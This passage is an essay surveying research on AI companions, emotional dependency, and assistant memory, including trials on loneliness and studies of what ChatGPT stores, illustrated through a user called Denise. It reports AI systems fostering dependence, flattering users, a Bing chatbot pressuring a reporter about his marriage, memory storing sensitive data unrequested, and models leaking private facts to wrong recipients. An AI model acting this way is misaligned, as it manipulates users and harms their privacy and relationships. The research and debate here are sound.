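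The study gives no rates, so it cannot show how common these faults were. The models it tested, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3, are long out of date. In the simulated sessions, the model supplied only the next reply at each point in a real transcript, so the client never responded to what the model wrote. The category of deceptive empathy is also too broad for a general assistant, because it covers phrases such as "I understand", which are mostly conventional and mislead people much less than "I missed you".

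INTIMA, a benchmark that Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite published in 2025, measures how models respond to users who treat them as companions. It has 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours, such as giving the model a name or professing love for it. The researchers classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. All four models they tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. These labels are useful for comparing models, but they don't show who benefits from a reply, and one that reinforces companionship may only be a kind answer to a lonely person.

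*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models in longer conversations. Each model held 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users, in both English and Chinese. Another model, trained on real users' messages, played the users. It shared private details only when the replies seemed to earn them, and withdrew if the replies lectured or rushed the user. AI judges then scored each tested model on ten abilities, from 1 to 10.

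The scale for boundaries and safety penalises diagnosing the user, promising too much, encouraging dependence and missing a crisis. It also penalises cold, bureaucratic refusals, so a model cannot score well just by being defensive. In English, average scores ranged from 7.56 to 9.47, and every model scored higher on this ability than on the other nine.

The judge also raised 1,169 flags under the five most serious headings, 1,155 of them for promising too much or fostering dependence. Only 538 flags were in the most serious class by severity, so the judge must have treated many of these as minor. One flagged reply told a user, "I'm happy to just sit here with you." Penalising such a sentence wherever it occurs would repeat the error that Psychiatric Times calls the "list of forbidden acts".

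Liu and colleagues left out acute crises for ethical reasons, so the high scores are weak evidence of how models behave in one. They also didn't compare the models with human counsellors. They treat deeper disclosure as a sign of earned trust, which makes sense for a companion, but a provider that profits from what people reveal could turn the same measure into a sales target.

### Conduct over months

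None of these tests followed a user's relationship with one assistant over months. *CompanionBench* gives many of its simulated users a history, but only as a short summary, so the models never build up a memory of their own. Gutheil and Gabbard note that a violation may be part of a repeated practice, and give the example of a therapist who hugs a patient and says "I love you" at the end of each session. A judge who read only one of Denise's conversations from July might find it kind and sensible, but would not see that she talked to the assistant most nights, or that it had stopped suggesting Lorraine because Denise had told it to.

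Knox and colleagues focus more on slow effects in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They describe 18 traits, four of them in detail: the lack of a natural end to the relationship, the risk that the company will discontinue the product, anxious or possessive behaviour, and a tendency to make users feel protective. The other 14 include flattery, unconditional friendliness, persuasiveness, tolerance of abuse, and exact, lasting memory. For the four main traits, they suggest causes, such as training for engagement, and possible harms, such as weaker relationships with other people. They present these links as hypotheses for others to test.

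Some of the traits are visible in a single conversation. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married, because he was not with the chatbot. Unconditional friendliness is harder to recognise as a violation, because each friendly reply may be fine, but a year of them might leave someone less patient with people who disagree. Providers, not assistants, discontinue products, so responsibility for that has to lie with the provider.

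Knox and colleagues compare a companion with a better-designed version of itself as well as with having no companion. By that standard, a provider could not defend a possessive assistant merely by showing that lonely people are better off with it than without it.

Researchers could study an assistant's conduct over months by having simulated users return for 100 conversations with the product's real memory switched on. They could then send the same requests from a new account. If the older account received more endearments or less disagreement, the assistant would have drifted. Liu and colleagues spent $675 generating about 14,000 English conversations, or roughly five cents each. At that price, 500 users returning 100 times would cost about $2,400 per model, though longer histories would cost more. Realism is a bigger obstacle than cost, because a simulated user stops phoning her friend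 only if the simulation makes her. To find out whether real users stop phoning their friends, researchers would need to follow them for months or obtain records from the providers.

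## When does reliance on an assistant become harmful dependency?

By July, Denise was writing to her assistant most nights and had stopped ringing her friend Lorraine on Sundays. The assistant may have displaced Lorraine, which would suggest dependency, but Denise's mother had dementia, her marriage was failing and she was sleeping badly, so she might have stopped calling anyway. Therapists have long had to make this kind of judgement about clients who rely heavily on them.

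### How therapists limit dependency

Therapists don't treat reliance as a fault. A newly bereaved client may need a lot of help for a while, and people who can't ask for help are often worse off than those who ask too much. The social psychologist Arie Nadler distinguished between asking for help to manage alone next time and asking someone else to solve the problem. Denise does the first when she asks how to tell her brother that she can't pay for Irene's care alone, and the second when she asks the assistant to write to him. Having someone else write a letter is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem if she can no longer face her brother without help.

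Ordinary routines do much to limit dependency in therapy. A session ends after about 50 minutes, and the client then has to manage without the therapist for the rest of the week. Therapist and client agree on goals, so both can tell when the work is done. Cognitive behavioural therapists also teach methods that clients can use alone, such as writing down a frightening thought and checking the evidence for it. They often space out the last few sessions so that clients can test themselves while help is still available.

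Dialectical behaviour therapy, which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people at high risk of suicide, allows more contact. Clients can phone their therapist between sessions, but only for help with using a skill in a real situation, getting through a crisis without self-harm, or repairing a rift with the therapist. Calls are usually short. The therapist asks what the client has already tried, helps choose a skill, and ends the call once there is a plan. Clients are supposed to ring before they hurt themselves. Because extra contact with the therapist might reward self-harm, clients who have already hurt themselves can't have any for 24 hours unless their life is in danger. Therapists may ask clients who ring too seldom to practise calling.

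Linehan also has therapists observe their own limits instead of following one rule for everyone. One therapist may take calls until midnight and another only until nine. Before they become resentful, therapists tell clients that the limit is for the therapist's own sake. If a therapist has a baby and can no longer take late calls, the therapist changes the limit and tells the client why.

| In therapy | How it limits dependency | With an assistant |
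|---|---|---|
| Sessions of fixed length | The client copes alone in between | No gap unless the user makes one |
| Agreed goals | Both can see when the work is done | Usually none |
| Teaching skills | The client needs less help over time | Possible, but it often just does the task |
| The therapist's own limits | The client tries a skill or another person first | It never tires, so it has none |

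Therapists' tiredness acts as a safeguard against dependency, though nobody designed it to. At midnight, without an assistant, Denise could have waited until morning, found some way to cope, or woken Lorraine. A provider could cap her use, but the assistant could not honestly say, as a therapist could, that the cap was there because it got tired. Copying the 24-hour rule would be dangerous, because that rule depends on a prior agreement with a trained therapist and on other help being available. An assistant can more easily copy the style of the phone calls by asking what someone has tried, helping them choose one thing to do, and letting the conversation end.

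### How common is emotional reliance?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate was based on what users wrote, so it could miss someone like Denise, who might never write that she needs the assistant.

Emotional support in general is more common. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) cites provider reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve it, and a national survey in which around 25% of American users had turned to AI for it. Both figures can be right, because someone who asks for forty recipes and confides once is among the 25%, even though only one of their interactions involved support. The paper argues that people usually come to this support by accident, for example by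 asking for help with a tense email and ending up complaining about the colleague.

Young people use AI this way more often. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of the companion users had one too.

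### Does using an assistant make people lonelier?

In the best-known trial, from OpenAI and MIT, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. The coefficient for daily use was 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale of 1 to 4, and 0.10 for dependence, on a scale of 1 to 5. These are correlations, because participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could have made them both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

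The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are mixed. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic (by 0.03 points) but less emotionally dependent (by 0.06). Both estimates adjust for time spent chatting, which the assigned topics may have affected, so they are weaker evidence of cause than an unadjusted comparison would be. Dependence was also low to begin with, averaging 1.45 after the first week.

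Shi and colleagues also report whether participants in this trial said, at the start and end, that they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned impersonal topics. Because topics were assigned at random, this suggests that confiding in ChatGPT caused the shift. But people don't always act on their stated preferences, and the group that confided most was not the most dependent, so preferring to talk to an AI may be different from depending on it.

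How the AI behaves also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Participants whose AI readily agreed with them became less satisfied with their interactions with people than those whose AI was neutral (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The effect was small (0.20 standard deviations), and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

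Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship, from cold and formal to warm and full of claims about its feelings. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions made people sadder when the week's conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100. People also rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. The warmer versions lifted people's mood slightly more during a conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, they had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression or anxiety.

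Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. They found it in 23% of participants, and estimated that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more would show it. The pattern is an early warning sign and isn't enough for a diagnosis. People liked a moderately warm version best and also became most attached to it, so a provider that trains its model on what users like in a first conversation may produce attachment without intending to.

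The trial closest to Denise's situation took an assistant away from people who already used one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the assistants' websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also socialized more in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16. Mood and general wellbeing did not change.

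Most of these people weren't confiding in ChatGPT, and 84% used it mainly for productivity. During the two weeks, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. An assistant may therefore leave people with less company just by being useful. The result is fairly uncertain, though. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, and 86% of the 14-day group finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the others. Everyone had also been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most dependent users might have refused. People with older accounts benefited more from stopping, but how much time participants normally spent with AI each day made no difference.

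The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily involved with their AI characters had lower wellbeing, which was associated with spending less time with people. But the study measured wellbeing and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to the app.

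### When AI relieves loneliness

Experiments have also found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness companion app improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students without it. In another study, texting a randomly assigned fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

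Closeness to a chatbot doesn't have to turn into dependency. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which active users reported growing attachment to a chatbot without growing dependency on it, though it is unproven whether such bonds count as attachment in the strict sense.

These findings are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a conversation can make someone feel better that evening even if months of such evenings leave them seeing fewer people. The results also depend on what the AI replaces. It replaced Lorraine for Denise, at least on Sundays, but it may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have watched YouTube alone.

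### Does long memory itself raise dependency?

Very few studies vary memory while keeping everything else the same. In one that did, Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a model that received summaries of earlier conversations and instructions to use them. These participants rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 in the other half, and saw it as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. But memory made no difference to most other measures, including how engaging people found the model and their emotional and social health. Warmth may partly substitute for memory, because even people whose model remembered nothing found the warmer versions more personalised.

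*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports a similar result. In it, 992 people talked to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a model with memory of earlier sessions, another used one with a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third used one with no information about them. People felt closer to the model each day, at about the same rate in every group. On the last day, the researchers tested over-reliance by having the model suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Memory didn't lead people to accept more of the impossible ones.

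Memory may have had subtler effects. People whose model had memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations), and the number of personal details they revealed grew faster from day to day. These comparisons were exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests, so either difference could be due to chance.

A smaller study found a similar pattern in disclosure. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, had 24 students talk to a voice agent with memory in ten daily sessions. When students felt that it remembered and understood them, they were more comfortable disclosing things in the next session. But students who had enjoyed earlier sessions were also more likely to feel remembered, and nobody used a version without memory, so the study can't show that memory was the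 cause.

The two randomised trials therefore give no good evidence that memory makes people dependent within a month. They provide little evidence about a year like Denise's, in which the record covers her mother, her marriage and her medication. Memory might matter most when someone thinks of leaving the assistant. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a questionnaire about bonds with AI, lists feeling that the deletion of an AI's memory is like a breakup as one sign of emotional dependence. Even a user with no such feelings may stay to avoid explaining everything again. A provider could test this by switching memory on for a random half of consenting new users, then asking both halves after a year to try a rival product for a week.

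Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap memory across emotionally supportive conversations, because they think memory speeds up attachment. The trials offer little support for this, and a cap would also make an assistant less useful. Without memory, it can't notice that Denise no longer mentions Lorraine, or remind her how she got through the last difficult call with her brother.

### Norms for users with and without other people

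Any norm against dependency has to work for people who have nobody else. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions and found that people value AI because it is available at any hour, doesn't judge them, and spares them the worry of burdening someone. A norm that helps Denise could easily make life worse for a housebound man of 80 whose wife and friends have died and who talks to his assistant every evening.

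The safest norm for both of them is that the provider should not cultivate the need. Its assistant should not say it will miss people, and the provider should not train it to maximise return visits. Shi and colleagues similarly want emotional support kept separate from measures of engagement. The old man could still have a friendly assistant under this norm, and would probably lose little. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with the colder versions were no lonelier at the end than people with the warmer ones, and they came to like their assistants better over the month.

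Encouraging other relationships is harder to do well. Shi and colleagues propose periodic prompts to share a worry with a friend, relative or professional. A prompt about friends would remind the old man that his are dead. The assistant should begin with the people he mentions, such as a niece who rings on Thursdays. If there are none, it could offer once to help him find a telephone befriending service, and drop the subject if he isn't interested. For Denise, an offer to find an hour when she and Lorraine are both free would help more than general advice about friendship. The findings of Zhao and colleagues also suggest the lighter approach of mentioning a person who might know the answer to an everyday question. Denise's brother may remember which soups their mother likes, and asking him would give the siblings something to talk about besides money.

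Fading support means doing a little less as the person becomes able to do more. The assistant wrote Denise's first messages to her brother. By the fourth, it could ask what she wants to say and comment on her draft, as a phone coach asks what a client has tried. This only makes sense for abilities that she wants to keep or is losing. She doesn't need to write every spreadsheet formula herself, and she should be able to say that she just wants the email done. Therapists reduce their support as clients find other ways to manage, but the old man may never find a replacement for his evening conversations. Reducing them on a schedule would be closer to abandonment than to therapy, so an assistant should fade its help with particular tasks but not its willingness to talk.

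A change from a person's own earlier habits is a better sign of harmful dependency than hours of use. The person might drop friends, ask about decisions they used to make alone, or become upset when the service is down. The old man would exceed almost any limit on hours, and break reminders, which some laws now require, would interrupt him as often as anyone else. Shi and colleagues suggest notifying users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, but that seems a bad moment because the person has just begun to say something difficult. They also suggest explaining the risk when people sign up, which is less intrusive, but users could easily forget the explanation within months.

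An assistant with long memory could instead raise the change with Denise, without anyone at the company reading the conversations. It might mention that she used to ring Lorraine on Sundays and ask whether she still does. It should ask rather than assume, because there may be an innocent explanation, such as that they now meet for lunch on Wednesdays.

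## What should an assistant remember, and when should it bring it up?

The assistant can ask Denise about Lorraine only if it has kept what Denise wrote about her. But it also used stored information when it mentioned the tension in Denise's marriage while Paul was sitting next to her. Therapists face the same problem and handle it partly through rules about records and partly through a sense of timing.

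### What therapists write down

American therapists may keep two kinds of notes about a client. The official record includes session dates, the diagnosis, the treatment plan, medication and progress. Another clinician can use it to take over the treatment, an insurer can check bills against it, and a licensing board can consult it when investigating a complaint. Psychotherapy notes contain the therapist's own thoughts about what the client said, such as a hunch that the client's anger with her boss is really about her mother. HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, gives these notes extra protection if the therapist keeps them separate from the official record.

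Clients generally have a right to see the official record and ask for corrections. If the therapist refuses because an entry seems accurate, the client can add a statement of disagreement. HIPAA gives clients no right to read psychotherapy notes. Where no law sets another period, the American Psychological Association's 2007 record-keeping guidelines advise psychologists to keep the full record for seven years after last seeing an adult client. For a child, the period runs until three years after the client comes of age, if that is later.

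Standard 4.04 of the association's ethics code limits psychologists' reports and consultations to information relevant to their purpose. A psychologist who writes to a university to support a student's request for extra time in exams should describe the student's attention problems but leave out her parents' divorce. The standard doesn't cover psychologists' own notes. It suits assistants well because each reply has a purpose, and the software has to choose which stored facts to give the model.

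Most of therapists' reasons for keeping records a long time don't apply to an assistant. No clinician will take over from Denise's assistant, and no licensing board will review its work. Its provider keeps her information to make the product more useful to her, which justifies keeping it only while it is useful. The case for private notes, where therapists can try out ideas about a client that may turn out to be wrong, is even weaker. If the provider stored untested guesses about Denise where she couldn't see them, those guesses would shape the answers she gets, and she would have no chance to object.

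### When therapists bring things up

Therapists mention much less than they remember. In 1913 Freud advised analysts not to explain a symptom until the patient was one short step from working it out without help. A therapist may likewise know for months that a client's brother drowned, and mention it only when the client wonders why she dreads her family's holidays at the lake.

The British psychoanalyst Wilfred Bion went much further. In *Notes on Memory and Desire* (1967), he told analysts not to remember past sessions, and wrote that every session "must have no history and no future". He reasoned that memory is an unreliable record of fact because unconscious forces distort it. He also thought that desires, including the desire to cure the patient, interfere with judgement, and that an analyst busy with what he already knows will miss what is new. Bion objected to analysts deliberately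 trying to recall something during a session, but not to memories that came to mind on their own.

An assistant that followed this advice would have no long memory, so Denise would have to list Irene's tablets every time. Analysts could follow the advice because they saw patients several times a week, and anything important was likely to come up again. But Bion's reason still deserves attention. If the file describes Denise as anxious, the model may misinterpret a plain question about an invoice as a sign of anxiety. Software also selects what to write down, even though it has no unconscious, and two studies have examined what it selected.

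### What ChatGPT remembered

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested it under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found such a request for only 84 entries. ChatGPT had stored the other 96% without a detected request. The search could have missed requests with unusual wording, but probably not enough of them to change the overall result.

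About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, most often health data. Just over half described the user's state of mind, usually something the user wanted. One entry recorded that a user had felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. Most entries were faithful to what people had written. A language model compared them with each user's history and rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana.

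OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request, which is consistent with 96% of entries being unrequested. But OpenAI also said that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember things like health information unless the user asked, and the sensitive entries are harder to reconcile with that. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, and users had requested only 84 entries of any kind, so ChatGPT must have stored roughly 60 or more sensitive entries unprompted. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o labelled the personal data and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

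A larger study found almost the same proportion among users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 people who donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. They searched in four languages for requests to remember something, allowing for misspellings, and found none for 95.36% of the updates. On its help page at the time, OpenAI told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", and explained that they could teach it something new by saying it. Users could delete entries, but the page didn't give them a good idea of where most entries came from.

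Zaman and Hoque focused mainly on health. A language model classified 41% of the memory entries as health disclosures, compared with 21% of conversations. The 41% is probably too high, because the same model gave 82% of entries the score reserved for text with no personal health data, and most of the supposed disclosures were details such as age or occupation. High-risk material made up nearly the same share of memory entries (3.63%) as of conversations (3.62%), so the figures don't support Zaman and Hoque's conclusion that memory disproportionately retains high-risk details.

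An assistant's notes can become outdated. In one example, altered to protect users, a question about a cough became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". That note stays until someone removes it, even though the cough may clear up in a week.

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, not the synthesis that has since replaced it as the default. Users' data exports apparently no longer include memory entries, so outside researchers could not easily repeat either study on the new system.

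### Facts in the wrong setting

Storing health information isn't wrong in itself, and Denise wants her assistant to know about Irene's medication. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain when sharing such information violates privacy. The theory defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than as secrecy. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, the kind of information, and the terms on which the person shared it. A woman who tells her doctor about a miscarriage expects the doctor to inform a specialist, but not her employer. Such norms are hard for an assistant to follow because it keeps facts from every part of a user's life in one memory.

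*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models withhold personal facts from people who shouldn't receive them. Models wrote messages on behalf of ten invented people, each with about 147 stored facts, to recipients such as a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 had labelled in advance which facts each message needed and which would be inappropriate, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. Some facts were inappropriate for at least one message. Over five attempts at every message, GPT-5 revealed 25% of these facts to at least one wrong recipient. The figure was 69% for Qwen-3 32B and 15% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o also left out more than half of the facts that the messages needed. In one message to a landlord about lease terms, a model disclosed that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended.

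Mistakes also add up over many tasks. With a single attempt at each message, GPT-5 had included 0.1% of the facts where they didn't belong after one task, and 9.6% after 40. Someone who writes to an assistant most days for a year should therefore expect a mistake eventually, even if each reply is very likely to be fine. Instructing GPT-5 to protect privacy made it omit necessary facts as well as inappropriate ones.

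These models are old, and newer training can do much better. The method in *It Takes Two* (2026) kept a small model below 5% on this test, compared with about 26% for the same model without it. But according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model trained further to be helpful may volunteer private matters, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that the test's published data is missing many labels and that some of the memories make little sense on their own.

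A remembered preference can be as out of place as a remembered fact. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models set aside a user's stored preferences when writing to third parties. For instance, an assistant that knows Denise likes short answers should not write a curt letter to Irene's doctor because of it.

Stored information can also spoil a reply that only the user will read. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a question and a set of memories, some of them irrelevant to it. For the median model, irrelevant memories distorted at least one of three replies in 53% of cases. The rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Qwen3. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail, but the cases are useful for comparing remedies. When the researchers gave the models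 only memories that closely resembled the question, the failure rate fell from 50% to zero, but the models failed to use helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%.

### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that models tended to agree more with users they had information about. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the added text was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so knowing the user cannot fully explain the effect.

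Part of the trouble seems to come from how memory systems take notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. They asked a model a question that the belief would lead it to get wrong, giving it either the whole conversation or only notes from a commercial memory system. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 gave up a correct answer for the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases with the full conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0. On science and medicine the rise was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

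The notes tended to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's objections to it. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the belief or argued against it. But if the user had admitted the mistake, the rate on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. Accurate notes often led models to correct their own errors, so memory seems to strengthen whatever it contains. Including the assistant's replies in the notes reduced the problem.

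Denise's file would have the same fault if it recorded that Paul never listens but left out that the assistant had once asked whether Paul knew how tired she was. A therapist who wrote down only clients' accusations would probably come to believe them. Pulipaka and colleagues, who also chose their cases to provoke failure, found that the median model deferred to users' stored beliefs in 98% of them, and even the best model did so in 59%.

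### A party menu in October

Suppose Owen asks an assistant in March about taking up running again and mentions that he had anorexia in his twenties. In October, he asks it for a menu for a party of twelve. What the assistant should do with the earlier remark depends on the rule it follows.

*Significant Other AI* (Park, 2026) proposes a system that would do some of what a close partner does: remember the user's vulnerabilities and check in before events that have been stressful in the past. Park argues that many people have nobody to do this for them. The design, which is untested, includes a safety module to keep the check-ins from becoming intrusive.

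| Rule | What the assistant does in October | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use any memory that resembles the request | Offers a menu "with your history of anorexia in mind" | Raises an illness Owen didn't mention, in a reply he may forward to a co-host |
| Remember nothing, as Bion advised | Suggests a menu, perhaps with calories per serving | May upset him by accident |
| Store no health information unless the user opts in | The same, if he hasn't opted in | Also loses useful facts, such as a nut allergy |
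| Follow contextual integrity | Keeps the illness out of anything the guests may read | Leaves it unclear whether to use the fact when only Owen will read the reply |
| Check in before likely stress | Asks how he feels about the food | Treats a host as a patient |
| Take it into account without mentioning it | Suggests an ordinary menu without calorie counts | Influences him without telling him |

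Taking the illness into account without mentioning it is closest to what a tactful friend would do. The hidden influence is slight, because party menus rarely need calorie counts and Owen can ask for them. If he asks what the assistant took into account, it should tell him. It would be wrong to leave out desserts on his behalf, because what his guests eat shouldn't depend on an illness from years ago. A check-in would make sense if he had asked in March for help with eating in company. If he writes in October that he hasn't eaten for two days because of the party, the assistant should respond to that, since he has raised the subject himself.

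### Norms for remembering

An assistant can work without keeping a record, which a therapist ordinarily can't, so users should be able to refuse memory and still get a useful product. On sensitive subjects, the assistant should ask them to approve each entry, not just a category. When Denise accepted sensitive memories in March, she was thinking of Irene, not of her marriage. Asking each time need not be a nuisance. The 65 people with entries in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 32 each, so if 7% were sensitive, each person would have been asked two or three times. Newer systems may store more. The assistant should show the exact words it proposes to keep, and if the user is upset, it should wait until the conversation is ending to ask.

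Dash and colleagues suggest another safeguard, a tool that warns users what ChatGPT might infer from a message and offers a less revealing version. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. This protects the user, but it hides a detail that would make the advice more useful, and it leaves the work of protecting privacy to the user. It also can't help Irene and Paul, who never agreed to appear in Denise's file. Standard 4.04's germaneness test would be a good limit on entries about other people. Irene's medication passes because Denise needs help with it, but an old story about Paul's drinking probably doesn't.

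Some entries should expire sooner than others. A trip ends on a known date, a bad mood may last a week, and a penicillin allergy can last for life. An entry about a mood or a quarrel could expire after a month unless the user returned to the subject. The assistant should ask before dropping anything that affects safety. Expiry would also have to apply to the assistant's searches of old chats, because Denise's assistant found her July remarks that way in September. She could still open those chats herself.

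When users correct an entry about their own lives or feelings, the assistant should normally keep their version. Given what Bensal and colleagues found, it should record their opinions about other people and the world as things they said. "In July, Denise said that Paul doesn't listen" is a better entry than "Paul doesn't listen". The file should also keep any doubt the assistant raised, much as a statement of disagreement in a medical record lets a later reader see both accounts.

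Corrections and deletions also have to work. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by having a user ask the assistant, in conversation, to forget one fact and change another. The best system carried out 47% of the deletions, and three carried out none, partly because the researchers' set-up gave them no suitable way to delete. Every system completed less than 4% of the edits, though this test was strict and also required the assistant to update other facts that depended on the changed one. These were research set-ups, and the major assistants may do better. Still, a provider should let users edit entries directly, and an assistant should not say it has forgotten something until the software has confirmed the deletion.

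The last norm is that an assistant should stay silent about a sensitive memory unless the request calls for it or the user has asked for a follow-up, and should never mention it when someone else is likely to read the reply. In September, Denise's assistant could have suggested a quiet restaurant without giving a reason. It could appropriately ask about Lorraine on an evening when Denise writes that she feels alone, but not in a reply about a spreadsheet.

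Goel and colleagues tried a version of this norm by having a second model check each retrieved memory and withhold sensitive ones unless the task clearly needed them. The share of messages that leaked something private fell from 58% to 32%, while the share that were helpful fell only from 75% to 70%. That is a good trade-off, but leaking something private in almost a third of messages is still far too often for someone who confides in an assistant about her marriage.

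### A companion that asks before remembering

*Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes a design that follows similar norms. Gumi is an AI companion with an invented life, and Relic is the software that controls what Gumi may remember. If a user writes that he is moving too fast and barely slept, Gumi first responds to him, then offers to remember those words and ask about them the next day. Relic stores them only if he agrees. Each entry has an expiry date and a limit on how often Gumi may bring it up.

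Permission to follow up is separate from permission to remember. By default, Gumi follows up once and drops the matter if the user ignores the question. The software may also skip a follow-up that is due, for instance during quiet hours. If Gumi describes a day as "accelerated" and the user replies that he was just happy, his wording replaces Gumi's. Users can also tell Gumi to forget an entry, or pause a subject without deleting anything.

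Relic also has a second, less reassuring file, in which the software flags possible problems, such as growing dependency, for the researchers to review. The software may then change Gumi's behaviour, for example by making it start fewer conversations, without showing the user the flag. Verì's rule is that a flag must never become a memory, so that a researcher's suspicion can't turn up in conversation as a fact about the user. Participants know that researchers review their data, which may be acceptable in a small study. In a commercial product, the company would have a private file of guesses about its users' state of mind, much like psychotherapy notes, but would not have a therapist's duties.

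There is almost no evidence yet on how well the design works. Verì and one other person each used Gumi for about a month in the summer of 2026. Neither asked to correct or delete anything, and the pilot did not deliberately test how Relic creates, corrects, pauses or forgets entries. Some parts of the software still bypass Relic's checks, and Verì has not verified that deleting an entry removes every copy. A more informative trial would add these rules to an ordinary assistant for a few hundred people, count how often they refused an entry, and check whether the refused and deleted facts stayed out of later replies.

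## Who else may learn what the assistant knows?

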